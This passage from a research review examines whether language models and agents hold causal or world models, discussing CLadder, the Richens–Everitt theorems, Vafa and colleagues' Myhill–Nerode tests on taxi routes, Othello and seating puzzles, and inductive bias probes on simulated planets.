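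These results count against a literal reading of the conjecture, since no encyclopedia states whether Quab causes Wahrg. Even if GPT-4 had read the general rule that causes form chains, applying it to things nobody has written about is more than reciting facts. A stronger objection to these results is that the same questions could be asked about who is taller than whom, so they require a model to follow a chain but not to distinguish observing something from bringing it about.

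The objection about understanding is also weaker than it looks, because most people know that germs cause disease from reading or hearing it, and few have measured anything themselves. Zečević and colleagues themselves write that a system is causal with respect to a question if it answers with the right fact about an intervention, wherever that fact came from. A test should measure whether the system can use what it has read to answer questions whose answers it has not read.

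### Whether a theory of mind needs a concept of cause

Tiehen assumes that people use a causal theory to understand one another. Some psychologists and philosophers hold instead that people simulate other minds with their own, imagining themselves in Sally's position to see where they would look. If so, people could predict behaviour without a theory of its causes, and Tiehen's argument, which sets this possibility aside, would need another step. The assumption is not a problem when the question is whether language models have a theory of mind in the sense used by Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, who also define it as a causal model.

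The claim that such a theory requires a prior grasp of causation rests on a method for defining terms that the philosophers Frank Ramsey and David Lewis developed. Suppose a theory holds that bodily damage causes pain, pain causes anxiety, and anxiety causes nail-biting. Without the mental words, it becomes a statement that there are two states, such that bodily damage causes the first, the first causes the second, and the second causes nail-biting. A newcomer could learn what "pain" and "anxiety" mean from this statement alone, but only if they already understood "causes". The claim seems right, but it adds no evidence that language models lack the concept of causation.

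Tiehen also has to explain why language models pass many false-belief tests, and proposes that they have learned how mental words go together with other words. A child who sees Joanna crying has to infer that she is in pain, since pain is invisible, but a language model can read both "crying" and "pain" in the sentence "Joanna is crying because she is in pain".

Tiehen's explanation fits some successes better than others. Many false-belief stories never mention a belief. In one, Sally leaves and Anne moves the marble, and the model has to predict "basket" without any words about mental states. The model could still be completing a familiar story, but that is a different explanation from Tiehen's.

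### Questions whose answers follow from a causal graph

Early tests of causal knowledge in language models asked about everyday causes, and they did not separate knowing causal facts from reasoning about causes, according to *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026). In 2023, Jin and colleagues introduced CLadder, a benchmark meant to separate the two. It contains about 10,000 questions at Pearl's three levels of causation, and a program computes the answers from a causal graph, according to *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025). Each question combines a graph of yes-or-no variables with a query, and a template turns them into ordinary language (*RE-IMAGINE*, 2025).

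The following example is of the same type. Half the patients with some illness have a severe form of it. Doctors give a drug to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, and severity is the only thing that affects both treatment and recovery. The recovery rates are:

| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 90% | 80% |
| Severe cases | 50% | 30% |

Would more people recover if everyone took the drug than if nobody did? Of the patients who took it, 80% are severe cases, so 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58% of them recover. Of those who did not, 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 70% recover. The drug looks harmful because doctors give it mostly to the sickest patients. Giving it to everyone removes the arrow from severity to treatment, so that half of those treated are severe cases:

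P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55

Learning from text can give causal knowledge. A counterfactual question about the same patients is how many of those who took the drug would have recovered without it. Of those who took it, 80% were severe cases, who have a 30% chance of recovering without the drug, and the other 20% have an 80% chance. So 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 40% would have recovered without it, compared with the 58% who did recover.

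A language model might get the first question right because medical textbooks describe many drugs that look worse than they are. One way to guard against this is to use invented terms, so that "zorb" affects "plim" and both affect "dax". Another is to reverse the usual causal relation but keep all the numbers. In this version, the drug affects how severe the illness becomes, and 80% of those who take it develop the severe form, compared with 20% of those who don't. Because severity is now an effect of the drug, there is nothing to correct for. If everyone took the drug, 58% would recover, and if nobody did, 70% would. The answer changes to no, and a model that had only matched the question to the familiar puzzle would get it wrong.

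*CRAwDAD* (2025) cites a CLadder score of 70.4% for GPT-4 when it reasoned in steps. On the counterfactual questions, GPT-4 scored 62.05%, where guessing would give about half. Reasoning models did considerably better on a sample of 100 questions. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini both scored about 92%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 89%. According to *CRAwDAD*, CLadder's three categories differ greatly in difficulty, so an overall score depends on how many questions come from each.

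*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that benchmarks of this kind put all the necessary information in the question and so measure "execution accuracy". A high score shows that a model can carry out a causal calculation when given the causal graph and the numbers. It doesn't show that the model would notice by itself that doctors give the drug to the sickest patients. It also doesn't show that the causal model is inside the network, because a reasoning model can write down the graph and the formula and follow them.

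Even so, the benchmark results bear on Tiehen's argument. Tiehen writes that a chatbot cannot grasp the difference between prayer causing rain and drought causing both prayer and rain. A model that reliably gave the right, opposite answers to the two versions of the drug question would be responding to this kind of difference.

### From adapting to change to a causal model

Other researchers start from what a system can do and prove what information it must contain. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes decisions in an environment that somebody keeps changing. The umbrella example from earlier shows how the agent's decisions can reveal a causal model.

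Suppose an agent bets each day on whether it is raining, without looking outside. One day an experimenter announces that, with probability *p*, a shop will hand out umbrellas to everyone, and that otherwise a plane will seed the clouds and make it rain for certain. The handout leaves the chance of rain at 0.3, so the overall chance is

0.3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 0.7*p*

A competent agent bets on rain as long as the chance of rain is above 0.5, which holds until *p* reaches about 0.71. The experimenter can recover the figure of 0.3 by raising *p* in small steps and noting where the agent changes its bet. An agent with the rival model, in which umbrellas cause rain, would put the chance at 1 − 0.21*p*. This never falls below 0.79, so the agent would always bet on rain.

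Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision tasks that meet their conditions, the agent's best decisions under all such mixtures of changes determine the causal arrows and probabilities among all the variables that affect its success. These include variables the agent never observes. If its decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the experimenter recovers an approximate model, which may lack some weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with a good causal model can use it to find good decisions after any such change.

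The conditions are demanding because the agent has to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, knowing what has changed but without a chance to practise. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had an unfamiliar treatment and has to make good decisions at once. Their proof also assumes that the agent's decision does not alter the environment, just as a bet on the weather does not alter the weather, although they expect this assumption could be relaxed.

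The theorem does not show that an agent can learn a causal model from text. If the training data do not determine the causal structure, no agent can learn it from them, so none can adapt this widely. If language models cannot learn causal relations, as Tiehen argues, there must be changes they fail to adapt to, and this can be tested.

Success in a single setting shows much less about an AI's causal model. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how each affects the patients' blood pressure and outcomes. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. Two causal models fit everything the AI has done and seen so far. In one, the first treatment succeeds in 20% of the new patients and the second in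 80%. In the other, the rates are 80% and 40%. The AI's choice would depend on which model it had, and the doctors could not predict that choice from any amount of data on the original patients.

### From reaching goals to a predictive model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem for agents that alter their environment, as agents acting in the world usually do. The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which each action in each state has a fixed probability of leading to each other state. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences.

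The extraction method has an agent choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door 70% of the time. An experimenter asks it to press the button ten times and to aim for the door opening either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. Each goal requires a different first move, so the first move reveals the robot's choice. When *r* is 6, the door will open more than 6 times with probability 0.65, so a competent robot picks that goal. When *r* is 7, the door will open at most 7 times with probability 0.62, so the robot switches. The experimenter concludes from the first moves alone that the door opens about 70% of the time.

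More presses give a more precise estimate. If the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, for all goals with up to *n* steps, then the error in an estimated probability *P* is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the door and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.23 when *n* is 10 and about 0.02 when *n* is 1,000. Even an agent that is only half as successful as it could be on long enough goals must contain an accurate model. Rare events are an exception, because the error can still be large relative to a very small *P*.

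The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. To open a door on its next move, a robot has to know which action is most likely to work, but not whether the chance is 70% or 20%, so we cannot infer that chance from its choices. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from such an agent, even if it always chooses perfectly.

Their theorem also requires less causal knowledge than the earlier one. The recovered model predicts what follows an action, which matches the claim that a system represents how actions change the state. It need not contain the causal relations between two things that are true at the same moment. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with the right transition probabilities for two variables could plan perfectly, even if those probabilities left the causal direction between them open. The agent needs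 to know which variable affects the other only when somebody changes the environment itself.

The original proof assumed an agent that never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that do, as long as δ is below one half. At one half or above, an agent could toss a coin for its first move in every test and reveal nothing. Cifuentes also found a simpler set of goals. A tester could ask the robot to choose between the door opening *r* times in a row and the door failing once. If the door has a 0.70 probability of opening, the probability is 0.34 for three openings in a row, 0.24 for four, and 0.30 for one failure. The robot's choice therefore changes between *r* = 3 and *r* = 4, which places the door's probability of opening between about 0.68 and 0.72.

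The theorem still holds when the agent cannot see the full state, even if all states look the same to it. Cifuentes finds this counterintuitive. It holds because the goals have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the button as often as required. Only its first move matters, and to choose that move it has to know how likely the door is to open. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If they referred only to what the agent can observe, it could succeed in some environments without knowing the probabilities. A time penalty might also make the result false.

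### Recoverable information and internal structure

Both theorems show that somebody could work out a model from the agent's choices. This is weaker than showing that the agent contains a separate structure that represents the world. For example, a table could list the best next action for every goal and every possible sequence of past events, up to some length. An experimenter could look up the door questions in the table and recover the 70% figure, although the number appears nowhere in it and no single entry is about the door's reliability in general. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses the model for planning, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

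A table of the agent's choices, like a table of conversations, would be too large to store, so a capable agent must produce its choices in some more compact way. The theorems don't restrict how it does this. A single structure could supply the door's reliability to every decision, or many separate shortcuts could produce choices that happen to agree. Only the single structure would be a causal common factor in Davies's sense, and finding out which is present requires changing something inside the network.

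Language models only partly meet the conditions. Initial training gives them no goals, since it only scores their predictions of the next token. Models that use tools to carry out long tasks are closer to the agents in the theorems, but their environments change over time, have no fixed list of states and are mostly hidden from them. Their competence is also uneven. If a model always fails at even one achievable goal, δ equals 1 and the guarantee provides no information.

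Richens and colleagues tested agents with uneven competence in an artificial environment of 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, but the recovered probabilities were accurate on average, and grew more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. It is unknown whether this holds for language models. A tester could try the method on a small scale by describing the door or the umbrella bet in a prompt, varying *r* or *p*, and checking whether the points where the model switches its choice all imply the same probabilities. If they did, the information would be available to the model, though possibly only in the reasoning it writes out. If each way of asking implied a different reliability for the same door, the model would not be basing its choices on a single consistent estimate.

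## Comparing a model's outputs with the known rules of a domain

In a board game or a street network, a tester can know every state and every legal move, and so can check a language model's outputs against the rules without examining the model's internals. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a test of this kind. The tester finds some pairs of move sequences that lead to the same state and others that lead to different states, then compares the continuations the model treats as possible after each sequence in a pair. For example, if two taxi routes end at the same corner, the model should treat the same onward routes as possible after both.

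### Why counting legal moves fails

Earlier studies of chess and Othello networks counted how often the network's next move was legal. A model can get a nearly perfect score on this test without any information about the state, although a model that gave some probability to every legal move in every state, and none to any illegal move, would have recovered the rules.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a stacking game based on Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns with room for 1,000 discs each, and carry on until the board is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. Consider a predictor that ignores the game and always gives each column a probability of 1/7. While no column is full, all its predictions are legal. Each column can hold any number of discs from 0 to 1,000, so the share of states with no full column is

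(1000 / 1001)^7 ≈ 0.993

The predictor is therefore right in more than 99% of states.

### Sequences that tell states apart

A better test uses a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s about finite automata. A finite automaton is a system with a limited number of states and fixed rules for which moves are legal in each state and where they lead. According to the theorem, if two states really differ, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other, though that sequence may be long. Suppose two boards in the stacking game differ only in the first column, which has three discs on one board and four on the other. Both boards allow the same moves until a player has dropped 996 more discs into that column. Another disc there is then legal only on the board that started with three.

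To determine what a model treats as possible, Vafa and colleagues count a sequence of moves as accepted if the model gives every move in it a probability above 1%. A sequence separates two openings if it is accepted after the first but not after the second. The test compares the sequences that separate openings for the model with those that separate them under the real rules.

To illustrate the scoring, suppose a board has two columns, L and R, with room for two discs each, and a model has learned only the shortcut "never choose the same column three times in a row".

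Compression precision compares openings that lead to the same state. The openings LR and RL both leave one disc in each column, so the model should accept the same continuations after both. But it accepts LL after LR, because LRLL doesn't have three identical moves in a row, and rejects LL after RL, because RLLL does. The pair therefore scores 0. It would score 1 if the model accepted the same continuations after both openings. Checking only the next move would miss this error, because the model correctly accepts both L and R after either opening.

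The other two scores use openings that lead to different states, such as LR and LL. After LL the left column is full, so the sequences L and RL are both legal after LR and illegal after LL. (The scores leave out longer sequences that begin with L, because L alone already separates the openings.) The model correctly accepts L after LR and rejects it after LL. But it accepts RL after both openings, so only L separates them in the model's outputs.

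distinction precision = correct separating sequences / all the model's separating sequences = 1/1 = 1

distinction recall = true separating sequences the model finds / all true separating sequences = 1/2

A tester needs both pairs of openings that lead to the same position and pairs that lead to different positions. A predictor that gives every column the same probability accepts every sequence of moves, so no sequence separates any two openings. It therefore scores a perfect 1 on compression precision and 0 on distinction recall.

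Larger domains have too many continuations to list, so Vafa and colleagues tested compression on a sample. For each pair of openings, they drew 30 complete continuations that the model accepted after one opening and checked whether it also accepted them after the other. If the model rejected any of them, the pair scored 0.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

The main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns in compass directions. A state consists of the taxi's current intersection and its destination, so there are about 21 million states.

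Vafa and colleagues trained networks from scratch on three collections of routes. The first contained the shortest path for each of several million real taxi rides. The second, called "noisy", contained the shortest paths after each street was randomly lengthened to imitate traffic. The third contained random walks, in which the taxi turned at random at every corner. The detours in the last rows of the table replace the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still leaves a way to reach the destination.

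| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in training data | 120 million | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Weights in the network | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Next turn is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe finds the current corner | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
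| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, detours at 1% of turns | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, detours at 10% of turns | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, detours at 75% of turns | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

All three networks do very well on the usual measures. Almost every turn is legal, and 97% of the shortest-path network's routes are the shortest possible. But all three do poorly on compression. Even the random-walk network scores only 50% when the test compares whole continuations, although it scores 100% when the test compares only the next turn.

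Forcing a detour at one turn in a hundred made the shortest-path network fail on almost a third of its routes, whereas a driver who knows the city can recover from a single closed road. In Pearl's terms, each detour is a small intervention.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their program started from 6,400 generated routes, used real streets wherever it could, and added a false street only when a route took a turn that does not exist. The resulting map has streets labelled north-west that run east, and others that would need flyovers. Adding random errors to correct routes at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one, so random errors alone do not explain the network's mistakes. The choice of routes may still explain some of them. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) re-examined the same network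 and found that these routes typically began 32 moves from the destination, compared with 9 in the training data.

### Why random walks teach more

A shortest path never includes a legal turn that would lengthen the trip. Training on shortest paths lowers the probability of both wasteful and impossible turns, and provides little signal for distinguishing them. Random walks use every street in every legal direction, so they show which turns exist. They also reach the same corner by many routes.

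The random-walk network had more weights than the shortest-path network and almost 40 times as much training data. Size cannot fully explain the gap in their results, because the noisy-path network had the same number of weights and 14 times the shortest-path network's data, and did no better. Part of the gap also comes from the test, which counts a legal but wasteful turn as possible. A network trained to find shortest paths can be expected to give such a turn a probability below 1%.

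Similar results hold for a language model already trained on ordinary text. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, fine-tuned Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights, on planning problems such as building a given stack of blocks. Part-way through a plan, they listed every possible next action and compared the probabilities the model gave to valid and invalid ones. Training data that covered more of the possible states, such as random sequences of valid actions, generally gave better results than optimal plans. Plain random sequences often returned to earlier states, so the researchers also made a version that never did.

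Changing what the network predicts helps less when the data stay the same. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the shortest taxi routes to predict up to eight moves ahead and to keep their activations consistent with those moves. Compression precision rose only from 0.11 to 0.14, and the share of valid routes with 1% detours rose only from 0.69 to 0.73.

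Longer training made more difference on random walks. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained for six passes through the data instead of one, because performance had not levelled off after one pass. A standard network then scored 0.65 on compression and produced valid routes 85% of the time with detours at 75% of turns. A network that also learned to predict its own next activations reached 0.71 and 95% on the same tests. The 2024 score of 0.50 was therefore partly due to incomplete training.

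### Othello and chess

The Othello networks of Li and colleagues offer another comparison between random and purposeful training data. One learned from synthetic games of random legal moves, the other from championship games. Vafa and colleagues obtained these scores in 2024:

| | Synthetic games | Championship games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression precision | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Distinction precision | 0.99 | 0.65 |
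| Distinction recall | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Valid games, random detours at 1% of moves | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Valid games, random detours at 10% of moves | 0.97 | 0.05 |

The synthetic network almost passes, so nothing in this kind of network or training prevents it from treating different move orders that lead to the same position as equivalent. The result is also evidence against the network using crude shortcuts, but not against it using a large set of precise ones.

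A model that almost always follows the rules can still break them when someone searches for its weak points. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 small chess networks and had a program play White against them. At each turn, the program chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. The program won if the network's top choice was ever illegal. In ordinary games, networks trained on the larger datasets made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time, but each of the 24 networks lost to the program at least once.

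Training on random games did not protect the chess networks. Among networks trained in the usual way, the attack succeeded in 97% of games against one trained on 10 million random games, and in under 40% against one trained on 16 million human games. Balogh and Jelasity think the second network looked better partly because its own moves tend to lead back to familiar positions. When they began each game with 60 random moves, the attack succeeded against the second network in 86% of games. That is still below 97%, so random data may not help in every domain as it did in Manhattan and Othello.

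Forced detours were a milder test than the targeted attack. Vafa and colleagues had also tried a harsher kind of detour, the legal move to which the network assigns the lowest probability. When White played these moves, the network trained on 10 million random games eventually made an illegal move in 52% of games, compared with 67% when White moved at random. Testing only with detours could therefore miss serious gaps. The targeted attack also needs no 1% rule, because it uses only the network's top choice. But a failed attack doesn't prove the model right, because a better attack might still succeed.

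### Seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues applied the same idea to general-purpose language models with a puzzle about three people and three seats. Each statement, such as "A is two seats away from C", rules out some arrangements. The state is the set of arrangements still possible, so different lists of statements can lead to the same state. Because the researchers couldn't access some of these models' probabilities, they asked the model whether a further statement was possible and let it reason in writing before it answered.

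| Model | Fully specified puzzles solved | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

Vafa and colleagues write that no model exceeded 40% on compression, but their table gives 0.53 for the larger Qwen model. Whichever figure is right, models that could nearly always name the seating when the statements determined it still often gave different answers about equivalent partial descriptions.

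The scoring exaggerates the problem. For each pair of lists, the researchers tried five further statements, and one disagreement was enough to fail the pair. Suppose a model follows the puzzle correctly but makes an independent slip on a fraction *e* of questions. Two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the expected score is

((1 − *e*)² + *e*²)^5

With *e* = 0.16 this comes to 0.21, GPT-4's score. A model that made mistakes on one question in six would therefore look as incoherent as GPT-4 did, even if it didn't systematically confuse states. One in six is still a high error rate for a puzzle with only six possible seatings, and GPT-4 made no mistakes when the statements determined every seat.

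Vafa and colleagues did not test people, so we don't know whether a person would pass. By the same formula, someone who judged 95% of the statements correctly would score only 0.61. The taxi test would be even harder, since a driver would have to judge 30 complete routes from each corner without any inconsistency. A fair comparison needs scores from people on the same questions, or at least the rate of disagreement per question alongside the all-or-nothing score.

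### What a low compression score means

The 1% rule for accepting a move also affects the results. If the network gives a turn 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after another, its two predictions are almost the same, but the pair fails. Vafa and colleagues repeated the taxi test with other minimum probabilities. For the random-walk network, on a smaller sample than in the main results, they found:

| Minimum probability | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
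|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At the lowest setting the network accepts almost anything, much like the predictor in the stacking game. No setting gives three perfect scores, which supports the original conclusion, but at 0.01% the network looks far better than the headline figure suggests. The two shortest-path networks score no higher than 0.34 on distinction recall at any of these settings, so the conclusion about them is better supported.

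A more serious difficulty is that a pair of routes can fail the compression test even when the network's activations encode the same location at the end of both. Beckmann and colleagues read the taxi's location from the random-walk network's activations at the end of each route in 146 pairs. They found the correct corner for both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test.

They then kept 60 pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. Compression precision was 0.983 when the destination was one to four moves away and 0.167 when it was more than 60 moves away. Illegal moves rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand between the same two conditions. Both routes still gave the correct corner in 99.8% of cases. Most of the failures therefore arose later, when the network failed to track its position during long continuations that were rare in its training.

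The low score from 2024 still shows that the random-walk network is unreliable for directions on long journeys, but it does not show that the network lacks an accurate map. Beckmann and colleagues found evidence of such a map in its activations. Emami and colleagues likewise report that some fine-tuned models had activations that separated valid from invalid actions even when the models' output probabilities did so poorly.

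### Newer models and less tidy domains

Developers have long since replaced the language models in the seating test, so the 2024 scores are not a guide to current systems. A related study, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), compares how six later models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, evaluate chess positions and transformed versions of those positions. For example, mirroring a position from left to right should leave the evaluation unchanged, and swapping the colours should reverse its sign.

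After a colour swap, a mirroring or a change of notation, a model's evaluations of the two positions differed by more than the value of three pawns in 13.0% to 40.9% of pairs, depending on the model. The models were much less consistent when a board without pawns was rotated by 180 degrees. At most 10.6% of those pairs had evaluations within three pawns of each other, and the models often called the rotated positions illegal. The test follows the same logic as compression, but it also measures skill at chess. The models' ranking for consistency on the tests other than rotation closely matched their ranking for accuracy against the chess program Stockfish.

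Written reasoning might make a model more consistent. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) measures compression inside a network that writes out its steps. For two prompts that lead to the same state, the score is the number of neurons active in both divided by the number active in either. On the study's state-tracking problems, the network grouped and separated prompts much as the true automaton does. These problems are small and artificial, though, and a general-purpose model can write down a wrong state and then reason from it consistently.

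All the scores based on the Myhill-Nerode theorem require a finite list of states and exact rules. Balogh and Jelasity's attack requires only a way to check which moves are legal, so it also works for rules that no finite automaton can capture. An ordinary kitchen or conversation has no such list of states, exact rules or check for legal moves. Researchers can instead fine-tune a model on a new task and see what it generalises from, or write stories about a world small enough that all its states can be listed.

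Suppose a story has three boxes, one marble and a character, Sally, who always sees the marble when she is in the room and otherwise remembers where she last saw it. There are three states with Sally present, one for each box. With Sally away there are nine, because the marble can be in any box and she can believe it is in any box. Two stories both begin with the marble in the red box and Sally leaving. In one, Anne moves the marble straight to the green box, and in the other she moves it to the blue box first. Both end in the same state, so a model that tracks the marble and Sally's belief should accept the same continuations after each. A third story, in which Sally watches the move from the doorway, ends in a different state, and the model's continuation should have her search the green box.

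## Teaching a model a new task to see what it generalises from

How people apply a new fact depends on which cases they treat as the same. For example, a taxi driver who hears that a corner is closed will change every route that passes through it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to test neural networks. The method is to fine-tune a network on a small new task whose answers depend only on the state of the domain, then see how it answers in cases outside the training examples.

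They call the test an inductive bias probe, but unlike the probes described earlier, it does not use the model's activations. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in one way when the data allow several. Every learner needs such a tendency, because no finite set of examples determines how to treat a new case.

### How the test works

The tester first postulates a world model, which lists the possible states and says which inputs lead to each. In Othello, the inputs are lists of moves and the states are boards. The test then has four steps:

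1. Give each state an answer of 0 or 1 at random, and collect 100 inputs with the answers for their states.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples.
3. Record the copy's answers to other inputs.
4. Repeat with 100 such datasets, using new random answers and a fresh copy of the network each time.

Nothing determines the correct answer for a state that is missing from the examples, so the test does not count correct answers. It checks how often two inputs get the same answer as each other:

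R-IB = P(same answer | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

R-IB stands for inductive bias towards respecting state, and D-IB for inductive bias towards distinguishing state.

In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa compares one of the test domains to a frog that jumps along a row of lily pads and calls out each move. Suppose there are two pads and the frog starts on the first. Four datasets cover every way of assigning 0 or 1 to the two pads, and each dataset contains only the inputs "stay" and "right". One network generalises from the frog's position. Another generalises from whether the last call was "stay". Their answers in the four datasets are:

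| Calls | Frog's pad | Network that tracks the pad | Network that uses the last call |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| right, left | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| right | 2 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| right, stay | 2 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

The network that tracks the pad always gives the same answer to inputs that leave the frog on the same pad, so its R-IB is 1. Its D-IB is 0.5, the highest possible here, because the two pads receive the same random answer in half of the datasets. The network that uses the last call has an R-IB of 0.5 and a D-IB of 0.25.

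Vafa and colleagues report rescaled scores, on which 1 is perfect. With two equally likely answers, the natural way to rescale is to double D-IB and adjust R-IB so that a network that answers by coin toss scores 0. That network then gets a D-IB of 1, while a network that always gives the same answer gets an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0, so the two scores have to be read together, like compression precision and distinction recall.

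### Planets and forces

The main experiment takes its idea from the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs cannonballs and tides:

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

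Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, which gave them 20 billion tokens of training data. Each token gave a position, and a network with 109 million weights was trained to predict the next one. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions (R² above 0.9999).

The states here are continuous, so the researchers used a more general version of the probe. They fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They compared its answers with those of an "oracle", a simple model that received these quantities directly. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

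They also fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. For the planets of our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. On a set of 10,000 solar systems, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law of gravity implied by the network's predictions. They repeated the search on five samples and got five different formulas, including *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). When they applied the same search to the oracle's predictions, it recovered Newton's law in every sample.

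Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. The formulas are weak evidence for this particular conclusion, because symbolic regression returns a formula even when there is little pattern to find. The simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the sun's mass, so one of the five formulas hardly varies. It is cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) if *m*₁ is the planet's mass, or cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂)) if *m*₂ is. The predictions clearly do not follow Newton's law, but they may not follow five other laws either.

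A second difficulty is that a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so no network could work out that mass from the positions and use it to calculate the full force. Vafa and colleagues largely answer this objection with a further run, in which they trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements reveal both masses. The network did just as badly on the probe, and its force predictions implied *F* ∝ *m*₁/*e*^*r*.

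### Lily pads and Othello boards

Results were better for the frog's pads. Vafa and colleagues tested five kinds of network: the transformer, the design behind most language models, and four designs that process a sequence one step at a time while updating a running memory (RNN, LSTM, Mamba and Mamba-2). Scores were high with two pads but fell as the number of pads grew. With five pads, the LSTM scored 0.78 on R-IB and 0.92 on D-IB, while the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. Even so, every network's top choice for the next move was always legal.

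For Othello, the researchers compared networks pre-trained on game records with networks that started from random weights and saw only the 100 examples in each small dataset. They also fine-tuned both kinds on more natural tasks, such as Majority Tiles, in which the network predicts whether the board has more black discs or white ones.

| Network | Pre-trained on Othello | R-IB | D-IB | Accuracy on Majority Tiles |
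|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | no | 0.228 | 0.990 | 75.5% |
| RNN | yes | 0.632 | 0.797 | 79.2% |
| LSTM | no | 0.438 | 0.681 | 78.6% |
| LSTM | yes | 0.563 | 0.610 | 90.1% |
| Transformer | no | 0.708 | 0.843 | 75.4% |
| Transformer | yes | 0.703 | 0.624 | 95.6% |
| Mamba | no | 0.303 | 0.929 | 81.6% |
| Mamba | yes | 0.682 | 0.728 | 93.7% |
| Mamba-2 | no | 0.468 | 0.896 | 82.1% |
| Mamba-2 | yes | 0.653 | 0.694 | 97.0% |

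Vafa and colleagues suggest that the pre-trained networks generalise from which moves are legal rather than from the full board, since the legal moves were all they needed for predicting the next move. The researchers split the pairs of different boards into those with the same legal moves and those with different ones. The transformer's D-IB was 0.458 for the first group and 0.625 for the second, so it was more likely to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same moves. The other four designs showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the networks often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

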